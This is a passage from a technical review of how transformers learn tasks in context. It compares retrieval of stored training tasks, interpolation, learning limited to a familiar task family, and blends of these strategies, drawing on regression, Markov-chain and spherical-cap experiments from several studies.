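| 2¹⁰ (1,024) | Beats retrieval but falls short of ridge |
| 2¹⁵ (32,768) | Matches ridge |

With 32 tasks, the result is evidence against the network combining stored tasks. It had stored both end vectors, and an equal mixture of the two, scaled up, would have solved the midpoint task exactly, yet its predictions were no better than retrieval's. With 32,768 tasks, the network succeeded at the midpoint, but a network running something like ridge regression would too, so this success is not evidence that the two ends played any part. The result with 1,024 tasks is hard to interpret because intermediate performance could come from a smoothed prior, a blend of retrieval and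 ridge, or something else.

### The comparison with the best smoothed predictor

A natural guess is that the networks departed from retrieval because of smoothing. A network has limited capacity, and if it cannot store thousands of vectors precisely, it stores a blurred version of each. The effect of network size partly fits this guess. In a smaller network, with four layers and 64-dimensional embeddings, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and adding layers or widening the embeddings raised it. But widening the embeddings of the larger network had no visible effect.

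Raventós and colleagues tested this guess. For each M, they used simulation to find the cloud size that gave the smoothed retrieval predictor its lowest loss on new tasks. This favored the smoothed predictor, because the transformer was not tuned on new tasks. The transformer still had the lower loss from 2¹³ (8,192) tasks onward.

The formula suggests that smoothing falls short because no cloud size reproduces the Gaussian prior of ridge regression. The stored vectors already have the right variance, 1 in each direction, and the clouds add ε² to it. Small clouds leave gaps between the vectors, while large ones make the prior too broad.

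The comparison therefore rules out the possibility that the networks trained on 8,192 or more tasks are retrieval networks with every stored vector blurred equally in all directions. Other kinds of imprecise storage remain possible. A network might store some vectors more precisely than others, or it might pull the stored vectors toward zero as the clouds widen, which would keep the overall spread at 1 and turn into ridge in the limit. Because the advantage began at 8,192 tasks, simple smoothing could still explain the intermediate result at 1,024 tasks on the path test.

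In the same study, Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of a small transformer trained on a finite set of tasks with those of one trained on a fresh vector for every sequence, then measured the averaged network's training loss. When the finite set had about 2¹³ tasks or more, the averaged network did little worse than the two original networks. With fewer tasks, it did much worse. Networks trained on many tasks thus seem to reach a solution close to that of a network that never had a fixed set of tasks to store. This is hard to reconcile with any account based on blurred copies of the training tasks.

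### Combining stored solutions to fit a new task

Combination and averaging set their weights differently. In the one-dimensional example, weights of 0.6 on +1 and 0.4 on −1 give a slope of exactly 0.2. As the context grows, a network that fitted the weights to the data would keep them at 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the retrieval predictor's weights go to 1 and 0.

Linear regression is poorly suited to testing whether a network combines training tasks. In eight dimensions, every vector is a weighted sum of any eight independent vectors, with positive and negative weights allowed. A network that freely combined eight such stored vectors would be doing least squares in unusual coordinates, and testing on held-out tasks from the Gaussian could not distinguish it from a general learner. A useful test needs tasks that a network can combine in principle but has never seen combined.

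In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with sine and cosine curves. They trained one GPT-2 model on five families of functions, each a single curve of variable height: sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x. For a second model, they replaced sin 3x with sums of sin x and sin 2x in varying proportions. They then tested both models on sums of other pairs, and on sums of all four curves that appeared in both training sets.

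Both models fitted the single curves almost perfectly after ten examples. On the six kinds of sum that neither had trained on, the squared error after 30 to 40 examples averaged 0.051 for the first model and 0.0017 for the second. Random guesses within the right range would average about 0.14. The first model had learned each curve but could not combine them for most sums. The exception was sin x plus cos x, which both models fitted fairly well. On the sum of all four curves, the first model had an error of 0.184 and the second 0.0007, even though the second had only trained on sums of two.

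The second model had seen sums during training, so its success on other sums is not clear evidence of interpolation. Every sum of the four curves is a linear function of the same four quantities, and training on one kind of sum may have been enough for the model to learn this wider family. The result was weaker for products, where training on one kind reduced the error on others by only about half. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMA-3 model on function fitting, and it too had difficulty generalizing from single functions to combinations.

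*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* has a result that looks more favourable to combination. The paper drew regression vectors for training from two low-dimensional subspaces at right angles, like two perpendicular lines through the origin, and test vectors from a subspace at an angle between them, a region that training almost never covered. For a one-layer transformer with linear attention (a simplified form that permits exact analysis), the paper proves that the error falls to the noise level at every angle between the two subspaces if the contexts are long enough. If the test subspace instead tilts by an angle θ out of the span of the two (all sums of their vectors), an excess error of q sin²θ remains, where q is the dimension of the span.

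The one-layer model works without stored tasks by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ over the context and multiplying the result by a fixed matrix. For standard Gaussian inputs, the average approaches the task's vector w. Training sets the matrix to keep the directions in which the training vectors vary and erase the rest. A vector inside the span of the training vectors is therefore preserved, however far it is from any of them. A vector tilted out of the span loses its component outside it, which has average squared length q sin²θ. Because the matrix is the same for every context, the model could not select one of the two subspaces based on the context, even if that lowered its loss.

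A GPT-2 model's behaviour is more informative because it could have learned to choose, as a Bayes-optimal predictor for those training data would. Its error also fell nearly to zero at every angle inside the span, and it failed outside. But the training vectors came from continuous distributions, so the model had no fixed list to store and seems to have learned the span itself. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the error likewise grew with the angle when training covered a single subspace, and Goddard and colleagues found that generalization was limited to a region when the training vectors came from a small enough cap of a sphere. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) develops a similar theory for nonlinear tasks, in which training encodes the shared geometry of a family in the weights and the context mainly locates the new task within it.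 The paper constructs transformers that can do this, which shows that the computation is possible but not that ordinary training produces it.

Yan and colleagues' internal measurements also provide little evidence that networks combine training tasks. In a second set of experiments, three frequent tasks made up 90% of the training sequences and many rare tasks shared the other 10%. With enough rare tasks, the networks solved new ones, and their activations on new tasks were nearly perpendicular to the frequent tasks' vectors. Deleting the activity along those vectors erased at least 84% of the benefit of context on the frequent tasks but no more than about 13% on new tasks. So the networks did not solve new tasks by mixing the frequent ones, though they might have mixed the rare ones, whose vectors the deletion did not target. However, Yan and colleagues could read summary statistics of the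 context from the directions that new tasks did depend on, which suggests that the networks computed the answer from the examples.

As of 2026, the case for interpolation as a separate strategy is weak. The clearest evidence is for averaging, but retrieval also predicts averaging. Smoothing has a full theory, but no experiment has shown that a network trained on a finite set of tasks follows it. Combination has appeared only where training included combinations or covered a continuous family of tasks, so the network may have learned the family instead of a way to mix its members.

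## Learning new tasks only within a familiar family

In family-limited learning, a network that has learned a whole family of tasks can solve tasks that were not in its training data, as long as they belong to that family. The network uses the context to identify which family the task comes from, if training included several, and which task within the family it is. For example, a network trained on straight lines and sine curves might fit a new line or sine curve from a few points but fail on a function that is neither.

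A small change to the one-dimensional example shows how easily this passes for full generalization. Suppose that every training sequence uses a fresh slope drawn uniformly between 1 and 2, so the number of training tasks is unlimited. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this training set combines the data with a prior that excludes every slope outside the interval. With noise variance 0.25 as before, it gives these estimates:

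| Examples | Interval prior, true slope 1.4 | Ridge, true slope 1.4 | Interval prior, true slope 0.2 | Ridge, true slope 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.12 | 1.21 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.06 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

The predictor finds the new slope, 1.4, faster than ridge regression does. Testing any number of held-out slopes from the same interval would give the same favourable result. The limit appears only with a slope outside the interval, such as 0.2, where the estimate stays at the nearest end of the interval. Retrieval also fails inside the interval, on slopes between those of its stored tasks.

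### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues tested for this limit with ten-dimensional regression vectors of length 1. They drew the training vectors from a spherical cap, which contains every vector within a chosen angle of a fixed direction. They trained a separate transformer for each angle from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere), in steps of 15°. Every training sequence used a new vector and contained 50 examples. They then tested each transformer on vectors in five-degree bands at increasing angles from the centre of the cap.

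Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upward, they did about equally well everywhere, even on vectors pointing nearly opposite the cap's centre. When the labels included noise of variance 0.25, this threshold was about 135°.

A 120° cap covers 75% of a sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The transition stayed near 120° in both cases, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of the surface covered. The transition also stayed near 120° with two, three or ten layers.

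Above the transition, the transformers again differed from the Bayes-optimal estimator for their training data. On a task outside the cap, the Bayes-optimal estimate approaches the nearest vector inside it. For a 120° cap and a test vector at 175°, that vector is 55° away, so the excess squared error is 2 − 2cos 55°, or about 0.85. The transformers' error was far lower. Even those trained on caps of 45° or more generalized somewhat beyond their cap, so the limit was less sharp than the Bayesian calculation implies.

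Specializing helped when the context was short. Transformers trained on caps up to about 90° then beat ordinary least squares inside their own caps. On long contexts, the 15° transformer did worse than least squares. Above the transition, the transformers performed close to least squares, but their error did not reach exactly zero after ten noiseless examples, whereas the error of least squares does.

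Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 at each of the twelve angles and ran the whole grid four times, training 480 transformers. They counted a normalized loss below 0.01 as success. With few tasks, the transformers failed on new vectors both inside and outside the cap. With many tasks, they succeeded only inside the cap if it was narrow, but everywhere if it was wide. They needed more tasks to succeed inside a wide cap than inside a narrow one, which suggests that the density of tasks matters as well as their range.

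Goddard and colleagues call the outcome with few tasks "in-weights learning", but a further comparison suggests that it was retrieval. They moved along the arc between two training vectors and compared the transformer's error with that of the retrieval predictor, which without noise picks the training vector that fits best. With few training tasks, the two did about equally well. With enough tasks, the transformer did better at every cap angle. (The paper's formula for the difference in error has the opposite sign from its description, but the text is clear about the direction.) They recorded the largest difference on each arc, so the result shows that the transformer did better at some point between the training tasks, but not necessarily along the whole arc.

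The arc test can rule out retrieval but not family-limited learning. An arc between two vectors in a 30° cap never leaves the cap, so a transformer that had learned only the cap would pass. The band test does separate a family-limited learner from one that works on the whole sphere.

Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in classification, at about 135°, and in a small nonlinear regression problem, at 60° or 135° depending on how they drew the parameters. They also discuss an experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) in which transformers failed on regression vectors perpendicular to all the training vectors. The two results are compatible because even a narrow cap contains vectors with some component in every direction, whereas Hill and colleagues left some directions out of training entirely.

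### Mixtures of function families

Earlier work had trained networks on several families at once. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, mixed two families of regression vectors in ten dimensions. The first entry of the vector was always 3 in one family and always −3 in the other, and the remaining nine entries came from a standard Gaussian. The Bayes-optimal prediction for such a mixture is

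$$f(S)=\sum_k \beta_k(S)\, f_k(S),\qquad \beta_k(S)=\frac{\alpha_k\,p_k(S)}{\sum_l \alpha_l\,p_l(S)}.$$

Here S is the context, f_k(S) is the best prediction if the task comes from family k, α_k is that family's share of the training sequences, and p_k(S) is the probability density of the context under family k. The formula looks like the retrieval formula with families in place of tasks, but each f_k fits a new task from the examples instead of applying a stored one.

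The transformer's error matched this predictor's almost exactly at every context length. Panwar and colleagues also collected the transformer's predictions on 20 test inputs and solved for the regression vector it was in effect using. This vector was nearly identical to the Bayesian one throughout.

They take this as evidence against the idea that a network first recognizes the family and then solves the task. In the formula, every family's solution contributes from the start, and the weights shift as examples arrive. The objection is fair for short contexts, but after enough examples nearly all the weight is on one family, and the output can't show whether the network chose that family in a separate step.

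To study tasks outside the training families, Panwar and colleagues built tasks from products of two inputs, such as x₁x₂ or x₃². Ten inputs give 55 such products. Each family used ten of them, and each task in a family gave each of those ten a weight. They trained on a fixed set of between 10 and 5,000 families, out of about 29 billion possible ones, and drew new weights for every sequence.

Panwar and colleagues compared the transformers with three kinds of regression. Least squares on the right ten products needs only ten examples, but it requires knowing the family in advance. Least squares on all 55 products works for any family but needs 55 examples. Lasso, a form of regression that favours solutions with few nonzero weights, also works for any family and usually needs fewer examples. The exact Bayesian predictor for all possible families required too much computation, so they substituted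 a transformer trained on the full range of families.

With few training families, the transformers did well on new weights within those families but poorly on new families, a limit that testing only on new weights would have missed. As the number of families grew, their performance on new families approached that of least squares on all 55 products and then that of Lasso, although for some numbers of families this ability faded later in training. Over the same range, performance on the training families worsened until it nearly matched performance on new families. The contrast between retrieval and generalization therefore applies to families of tasks as well as to individual tasks. When trained on few families, these networks had a short list of families and could learn any task within one of them.

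In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) used families with less in common. One mixture contained dense linear functions of 20 inputs and sparse ones in which only two inputs mattered. After 16 examples, the transformer trained on the mixture was about as accurate on each family as a transformer trained on that family alone. The single-family transformers each did poorly on the other family. On functions with three to seven relevant inputs, the mixture-trained transformer's predictions fell between those of the two single-family transformers.

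To test for a general ability to combine families, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained another transformer on straight lines and sine curves and tested it on weighted sums of the two. It did reasonably well when either the line or the curve dominated the sum, but its predictions became erratic when both contributed substantially. It also failed on sine curves with frequencies much higher or lower than those common in training. The mixture formula also averages the two specialists when the examples don't make the family clear, so the in-between predictions for sparse functions don't require an ability to combine families.

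Later work largely supports this reading. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks, and tested each model on all three. On an unfamiliar family, a model's error approached the error from using gradient descent to fit a function from its training family to the same examples. A model trained on linear functions of 20 inputs even had a spike in error at exactly 20 examples when tested on another family. Linear regression typically has this spike when the number of examples equals the number of unknowns, so the model was probably fitting a linear function to nonlinear data.

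Wang and colleagues also trained models to estimate a linear rule and report its result using arbitrary label vectors that appeared in the context. When the training labels were more varied, the models could use labels they had never seen. Varied labels no longer helped when the underlying rule became quadratic.

Goddard and colleagues suggest that the type of shift explains why models succeed on caps but fail on sums. Every vector on the sphere defines a linear function, so least squares works outside the cap exactly as it does inside. Lasso can likewise fit Panwar and colleagues' new families without any change to its procedure. A sum of a line and a sine curve, however, needs a procedure that neither training family requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if training rarely covers the region between two families, it may provide little evidence about which algorithm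 applies there. Zhang and colleagues' results on sums of sine curves fit this explanation too, since a model trained on some sums could fit others.

### Choosing the simplest sufficient family

One family can also contain another, and then the data alone may never rule out the larger one. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Markov chains of order 1, where the next symbol depends only on the current one, and of order 3, where it depends on the last three. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain that ignores the two earlier symbols. The researchers drew a new chain for every sequence, so the transformers had no fixed list of chains to store.

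Their baseline is the Bayesian mixture over the two orders. For a long context of T symbols from a vocabulary of V, the log-probability of the context under order s is approximately

$$\log p(S\mid s)\approx \text{(log-likelihood of the best-fitting chain)}-\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T.$$

The last term penalizes a family for its number of free probabilities. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 and an order-3 chain has 54. At T = 300, the order-3 penalty is about 137 nats larger, but on order-1 data the order-3 family would typically gain only about 24 nats by fitting chance patterns, so the order-1 family scores better. On data from an order-3 chain, the order-3 family's better fit gains log-likelihood in proportion to T, which eventually outweighs a penalty that grows only as log T.

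The trained transformers did the same. On new order-1 chains, their predictions matched the frequencies of symbol pairs in the context, and on new order-3 chains they matched the frequencies of four-symbol sequences. Deora and colleagues found the same pattern in regression with 20 inputs, where half the training tasks used only the first ten. With 15 examples, many 20-entry weight vectors fit the data perfectly, but the transformer's answers were close to those of the ten-entry solution. The Bayesian predictor also favours the smaller family, because a randomly drawn 20-entry vector would almost never produce 15 labels that the first ten inputs explain exactly.

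Order-4 chains lie outside both training families. On these, the transformer used order-3 statistics, which belong to the more complex of the two families. Order-2 chains are a less clear case, because they are technically order-3 chains but training almost never produced one. On these, the transformer's predictions did not follow order-1 statistics, and they were only slightly closer to one of orders 2 and 3 than to the other. Deora and colleagues measured the mismatch between the predictions and each order's statistics, then calculated how much larger the second-smallest mismatch was than the smallest, as a fraction of the smallest. The result was 1.62 on order-1 chains and 1.07 on order-3 chains, but 0.11 on order-2 chains.

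A transformer trained only on order-3 Markov chains kept using order-3 statistics on order-1 data, so the preference for simple explanations came from the simple tasks in training. Panwar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with sums of sine and cosine waves. With short contexts, their transformers favoured whichever frequencies, low or high, were more common in training. The definition of a task family therefore has to include how probable each task is, as well as which tasks it permits.

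### Predicting the error outside the family

If a network is limited to a family, the Bayesian predictor for that family should also predict how badly the network does outside it. Feder and Urbanke (2026) made such predictions, in bits, in *Learning Source Structure*. Their baseline, "informed Bayes", is the generalizing predictor for the training family. It is given the family and its prior but not the parameters of the current sequence.

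In one family, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and the two values followed independent Markov chains. Every sequence used the same table matching pairs to symbols but had new transition probabilities. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn two 8 × 8 tables with 112 free probabilities, compared with 4,032 for one that treats the symbols as unrelated. In ordinary tests with new transition probabilities, the gap between four-layer transformers and informed Bayes was always less than 0.05 bits per symbol in both training runs. Transformers trained on an equal mixture of three families also came close to the Bayesian average over them. After four symbols, the gap for the four-layer models was about 0.005 bits in one run and 0.003 in the other.

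To leave the family, Feder and Urbanke randomly relabelled the 64 symbols in each test sequence without telling either predictor. Under the old table, the two values no longer follow independent chains. Informed Bayes can still fit only a pair of independent chains, so however long the sequence is, its extra loss per symbol over a predictor that knows the source never settles below

$$\big[H(a_{t+1}\mid a_t)+H(b_{t+1}\mid b_t)\big]-H(a_{t+1},b_{t+1}\mid a_t,b_t),$$

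where aₜ and bₜ are the two values that the old table assigns to symbol number t, and H is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The difference is the information about the next pair that separate predictions of its two values cannot use.

For sources whose transitions were concentrated on a few symbols, the predicted limit of the extra loss was 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for informed Bayes and 2.309 for the transformer. For more evenly spread transitions, the predicted limit was 0.966 bits, and the extra loss was 1.039 for informed Bayes and 1.040 for the transformer. A predictor that treated the symbols as unrelated would eventually learn the relabelled chain, so the remaining extra loss comes from the assumed structure rather than from unpredictable data.

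This is strong evidence for family-limited learning because the loss outside the family matches a number calculated in advance. Poor performance on unfamiliar inputs alone would be much weaker evidence. Informed Bayes also predicted the extra loss after both chains changed mid-sequence (0.345 bits, against a measured 0.350), although any predictor that handles the two values separately and symmetrically would have twice as much extra loss when both chains change as when one does. Feder and Urbanke caution that a matching loss doesn't prove that a transformer computes a posterior. Their experiments used at most 64 symbols and 26 million parameters.

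### What "general" refers to

Ridge regression, which isn't optimal beyond linear rules, is a hard case for the definition. If the true rule is y = x² and the inputs are standard Gaussian, the best linear fit has a slope of zero because positive and negative inputs cancel. As the context grows, ridge's estimate approaches zero and its squared error approaches the average of x⁴, which is 3. By the definition at the start, ridge is a family-limited learner whose family is the linear functions.

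The definition therefore needs a reference distribution of tasks, such as the one that the generalizing predictor of Wurgaft and colleagues is based on. A network is family-limited relative to that distribution if it matches the generalizing predictor only on the part that training covered. The same transformer, trained on a 60° cap, can be general relative to the cap and family-limited relative to the sphere.

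No learner could pass with every possible reference, so "general" has to be judged against a chosen one. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this "no free lunch", meaning that test tasks can't be totally unrelated to training tasks. A researcher can always choose a reference narrow enough for the network to pass, but the label is still informative when the reference is wider than the training data and the researcher states it. Goddard and colleagues' result for wide caps meets that condition, but success on new slopes between 1 and 2 in the opening example does not.

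The shape of the reference matters as well as its extent. A Gaussian prior gives every slope some probability, so with enough examples ridge can estimate even a slope of 100, whereas the estimates of the predictor in the opening example always stay within its interval. The inputs need a stated range too. Ridge's formula applies to any inputs, but a transformer may have learned a procedure that works only on inputs like those in training. When Goddard and colleagues used tasks from the whole sphere and restricted the inputs to a cap instead, they found another transition, noisier than the first, at about 105°.

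## Mixtures of retrieval and general learning

On the path between two training vectors, the network that Raventós and colleagues had trained on 1,024 tasks did better than retrieval and worse than ridge regression. One could say that this network mixes the two strategies, but that could mean at least four things:

- The network blends the strategies, so its output on any input is a weighted average of their predictions.
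- The network switches strategies depending on the input, for instance by retrieving when the context is short and fitting a new task when it is long.
- The network has stored some of its training tasks and handles the rest as it would handle new ones.
- Each training run produces a network with a single strategy, and only the average over runs looks mixed.

The one-dimensional example shows the difference between one network that blends retrieval with ridge regression and a set of networks that each use only one of them. The stored slopes are −1 and +1, the true slope is 0.2, and the context has five examples. Retrieval estimates 1.00 and ridge estimates 0.19, so an equal blend estimates 0.59. If half the training runs produced retrieval networks and half produced ridge networks, the average estimate would also be 0.59, but no single network would give that estimate. The blend has a squared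 error of 0.16, while the separate networks average 0.32.

A switching network could do much better than retrieval or ridge regression alone. Suppose it starts with equal probability on each strategy and updates by Bayes' rule, so that a strategy gains weight when it predicted the context well. Unlike plain retrieval, this network takes the size of the errors into account. Five examples with slope 0.2 fit neither stored slope, so retrieval's weight falls to about 0.4% and the network estimates a slope of 0.19. When the true slope is 1, retrieval's weight rises to 79%.

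Researchers can see partial storage only if they score each training task separately. A network that had stored +1 but not −1 would get +1 almost exactly right after one example, but would learn −1 as slowly as ridge regression does.

### Four predictors for Markov chains

Much of the evidence for blending comes from sequences of discrete states. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on fixed sets of M Markov chains, with M ranging from 4 to 2,048. Each chain had ten states, and they drew each row of its transition table from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of probabilities that sum to one. Each training sequence contained 512 states from one chain, and the network predicted every state from the ones before it.

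Park and colleagues described the networks with four predictors, which differ in two respects. A predictor can retrieve training chains or infer the probabilities from the context alone, and it can use either how often each state occurred or how often each state followed another. Write i for the current state, Tₘ(i, j) for the probability that chain m moves from i to j, pₘ for the chain's share of the training sequences, and πₘ(x) for the share of time it spends in state x in the long run. Both retrieval predictors then have the form

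$$P(j\mid S)=\frac{\sum_m p_m L_m\,T_m(i,j)}{\sum_m p_m L_m},$$

where S is a context of t states x₁, …, xₜ. They differ in the likelihood Lₘ:

$$L_m^{\text{state}}=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\pi_m(x_s),\qquad L_m^{\text{transition}}=\prod_{s=2}^{t}T_m(x_{s-1},x_s).$$

The inference predictors don't use the training chains. With k states, they are

$$P^{\text{state}}(j\mid S)=\frac{n_j}{t},\qquad P^{\text{transition}}(j\mid S)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k},$$

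where nⱼ counts the occurrences of state j, nᵢⱼ counts the moves from i to j, and nᵢ counts all moves out of i.

Transition retrieval is the retrieval predictor for this problem, except in how it treats the first state. Gibson and colleagues derive that transition inference is the generalizing predictor if every possible row of transition probabilities is equally likely. The two state-based predictors are cruder because they ignore the order of states in the context. State retrieval still predicts with complete transition tables, but it uses only the state frequencies to weight them.

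An example with two states, A and B, shows how the predictors differ. One training chain repeats its current state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Both chains spend half their time in each state. The context is AAABBBBAAA, which could easily come from a held-out chain that repeats its state with probability 0.7. The table gives each predictor's probability that the next state is A, for this context and for a shuffled version of it.

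| Predictor | Name in Park and colleagues | AAABBBBAAA | ABABAABABA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State retrieval | Uni-Ret | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Transition retrieval | Bi-Ret | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| State inference | Uni-Inf | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Transition inference | Bi-Inf | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The two chains have the same long-run state frequencies, so state retrieval can't tell them apart and averages 0.9 and 0.1. Transition retrieval counts seven repeats and two changes, which favours the repeating chain by 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1. Transition inference counts four moves to A out of five from A, which gives 5/7. If the context continued for thousands of states, transition inference would approach the correct 0.7, while transition retrieval would stay at 0.9.

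### The shuffling test

The last column of the table is the basis for a test. Shuffling a context keeps the state frequencies but destroys the information in the transitions. Park and colleagues therefore read a full transition table off the network's predictions before and after shuffling the states in each sequence, and measured how much the transition table's KL divergence from the true one changed. A large change indicates that the network uses transitions, and a small change indicates that it uses only state frequencies.

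To check for retrieval, Park and colleagues used a different test. They drew M new random chains, then gave the network a sequence from a chain that was in neither the new set nor the training set. The predicted transition table should be closer to the training chains than to the new ones if the network relies on stored chains, whereas it should be no closer to one set than to the other if the network infers the table from the context.

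The two scores together sorted the trained networks into four groups, which formed connected regions when plotted by number of chains and amount of training. Networks trained on few chains used retrieval, while those trained on many chains for long enough inferred from transitions. Park and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs directly with the four predictors, and the results supported the grouping. This comparison is a useful check on the shuffling test, because a shuffled sequence looks unlike anything in training and a network could respond to it in ways that none of the four predictors describes.

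Changes to the set-up moved the regions in ways that fit this account. When each token recorded the latest transition as well as the state, the state-retrieval region disappeared, presumably because transitions had become as easy to use as states. Making the network's embeddings four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for transition inference sixteenfold, to 1,024. Park and colleagues suggest that a larger network can store more chains.

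With two states, transition inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. Park and colleagues attribute this to how easily a network can store such small tables. But a two-state chain has two free probabilities, so if these are uniformly distributed, the nearest of 2,048 training chains to a new one is typically only about 0.01 away. At that distance, a test based on outputs can hardly distinguish retrieval from inference, as with the 1,000 one-dimensional slopes discussed earlier.

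### Fitting the outputs with a weighted sum

The tests assign each network to one group, but a network near a boundary might combine predictors. To measure this, Park and colleagues looked for the weighted average of the four predictors that best matched a network's outputs:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\big(p_{\text{net}}(S)-\sum_{a} w_a\,p_a(S)\big)^2\Big],\qquad w_a\ge 0,\quad \sum_a w_a=1.$$

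Here p_net is the network's prediction and pₐ is the prediction of predictor a. The weights may differ between networks and between stages of training, but a given network at a given stage has the same weights for every sequence, so the fit is a strict test of blending. Park and colleagues report almost perfect fits in all their settings, and the predictor with the most weight generally matched the result of the two tests.

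They fitted the weights only on sequences from training chains, where many different weights can fit well. In the two-state example, after a long context from the chain that repeats its state with probability 0.9, both transition predictors approach 0.9, so any split of the weight between them gives nearly the same output. On the held-out chain with probability 0.7, however, transition retrieval predicts 0.9 and transition inference predicts 0.7, so an equal split predicts 0.8.

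Held-out chains are thus a much harder test. Park and colleagues kept the weights from the training chains, applied them to the four predictors on new chains, and compared the resulting error with the network's. The weights predicted how the held-out error rose and fell over training, including a large change at a point where the error on training chains hardly moved. This is the best evidence that the weights describe something real about the network. But it concerns average error rather than the prediction on each sequence, so a network that retrieved on some new sequences and inferred on others might produce a similar curve.

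### Predicting the weight from the training conditions

Park and colleagues needed a new set of weights for every network and stage of training. Wurgaft and colleagues instead tried to calculate the weight in advance. They reduced the list to the two reference predictors and modelled the output as

$$f(S)=p\,f_{\text{retrieval}}(S)+(1-p)\,f_{\text{general}}(S),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{retrieval}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{general}}^{\beta}\big),$$

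where N is the number of training steps. The loss term, which contains ΔL(M), measures how much better the retrieval predictor does on the training tasks, and its influence grows with training. The complexity term compares how much space each predictor needs once its code and data are compressed, so it favours the general predictor when there are many tasks to store.

Wurgaft and colleagues interpret p as the posterior probability that an ideal learner with a preference for simplicity would assign to the retrieval predictor after N steps. The only free parameters are α, β and γ, which they fitted to the outputs of networks saved at different stages of 11 training runs. They then tested the formula on combinations of N and M left out of the fit.

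They ran the comparison in three settings:

- In the urn task, each training task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball. The network sees a series of draws, with each ball returned to the urn, and predicts the next one. The general predictor uses the observed proportions, with a small added count for each type.
- The regression task is the one described at the start, with M fixed Gaussian vectors.
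- The classification task, also described earlier, is to label a noisy copy of a stored item.

The model predicted the networks' outputs with a mean R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.97 in regression. The mean agreement in classification was 0.92, and the mean rank correlation in the urn task was 0.97. These means cover 72 grids of N and M, with different context lengths, task dimensions and network widths. The calculated p also had a correlation of 0.98 or higher with relative distance, a score that shows which of the two predictors a network's outputs are closer to.

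Three parameters leave little room for overfitting, so this is strong evidence that the weight depends on training conditions in an orderly way, but weaker evidence for blending itself. As Wurgaft and colleagues point out, one predictor or the other accounts for most behaviour except at intermediate values of N and M, and the change between them is rapid. A rule that picked the right predictor for each network, without blending, might therefore score well over most of a grid. The rank correlation is also a limited test because it depends on the order of the predicted values and not on their size.

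The formula also gives p the same value for every context. A Bayesian learner that was unsure which predictor applied would revise p as it saw more examples, as the switching network does in the one-dimensional example. On training tasks, this revision would matter little in long contexts, where both predictors converge on the true task. But on the held-out slope of 0.2, weighting the two predictors equally throughout gives 0.59, while revising the weight gives 0.19. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula only on sequences from training tasks, and list held-out tasks as an important next step.

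### Switching with the context

Park and colleagues report that changing the context length alone can change which predictor best describes a network. The performance of ideal predictors at different context lengths gives some reason to expect this. Gibson and colleagues computed the loss of the same four predictors, under different names and with slightly different counts, on training sequences from 128 chains. Transition retrieval came close to its best loss after about 100 states, while state retrieval needed about 1,000. Transition inference caught up with transition retrieval only after about 10,000.

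State retrieval did better than transition inference in short contexts, because recognizing a known chain, even from state frequencies alone, takes less data than estimating a hundred probabilities. Transition inference did better in long contexts, so a network capable of both would reduce its training loss by shifting from state retrieval to transition inference as the context grew. But a network capable of transition retrieval would not benefit from this shift, because transition retrieval has the lowest loss on training chains at every context length.

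A change in the best description also does not prove a switch. The smoothed predictor that Lin and Lee analysed behaves like retrieval after a few examples and like a general learner after many, although it follows one formula throughout. The Bayesian mixture that Panwar and colleagues matched to their transformers also shifts weight gradually from one family to another. To show switching, a researcher would have to find that the weights themselves depend on the context, for example by fitting them separately at each context length, on both held-out and training chains.

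### Runs that end up with different strategies

To see how runs differed, Kirsch and colleagues trained small transformers on scrambled-digit tasks, using 32 random seeds for each number of tasks, and recorded the final training losses. Almost all the losses fell into two clusters. In the memorizing cluster, which included both pure memorization and retrieval, the loss rose with the number of tasks because a network of fixed size had more to store. Starting at around 6,000 tasks, some runs reached a lower loss by learning a general procedure. With enough tasks, every run did so.

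Hardly any of the 32 runs near 6,000 tasks produced a network resembling their average. The losses on held-out tasks also fell into two clusters for both MNIST and KMNIST, but the change was much smoother for Fashion-MNIST.

Gibson and colleagues found a similar split in Markov chains. They trained 64 networks with different seeds on 94 chains, close to the number at which transition inference first appears. Some networks developed the circuit for transition inference early in training, and the others still lacked it after 50,000 steps. In a related experiment with 16 seeds and varying numbers of chains, the strength of that circuit was usually either high or low.

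Their explanation starts from a blend. Suppose that two circuits, a and b, contribute to the prediction in proportions ϑ and 1 − ϑ:

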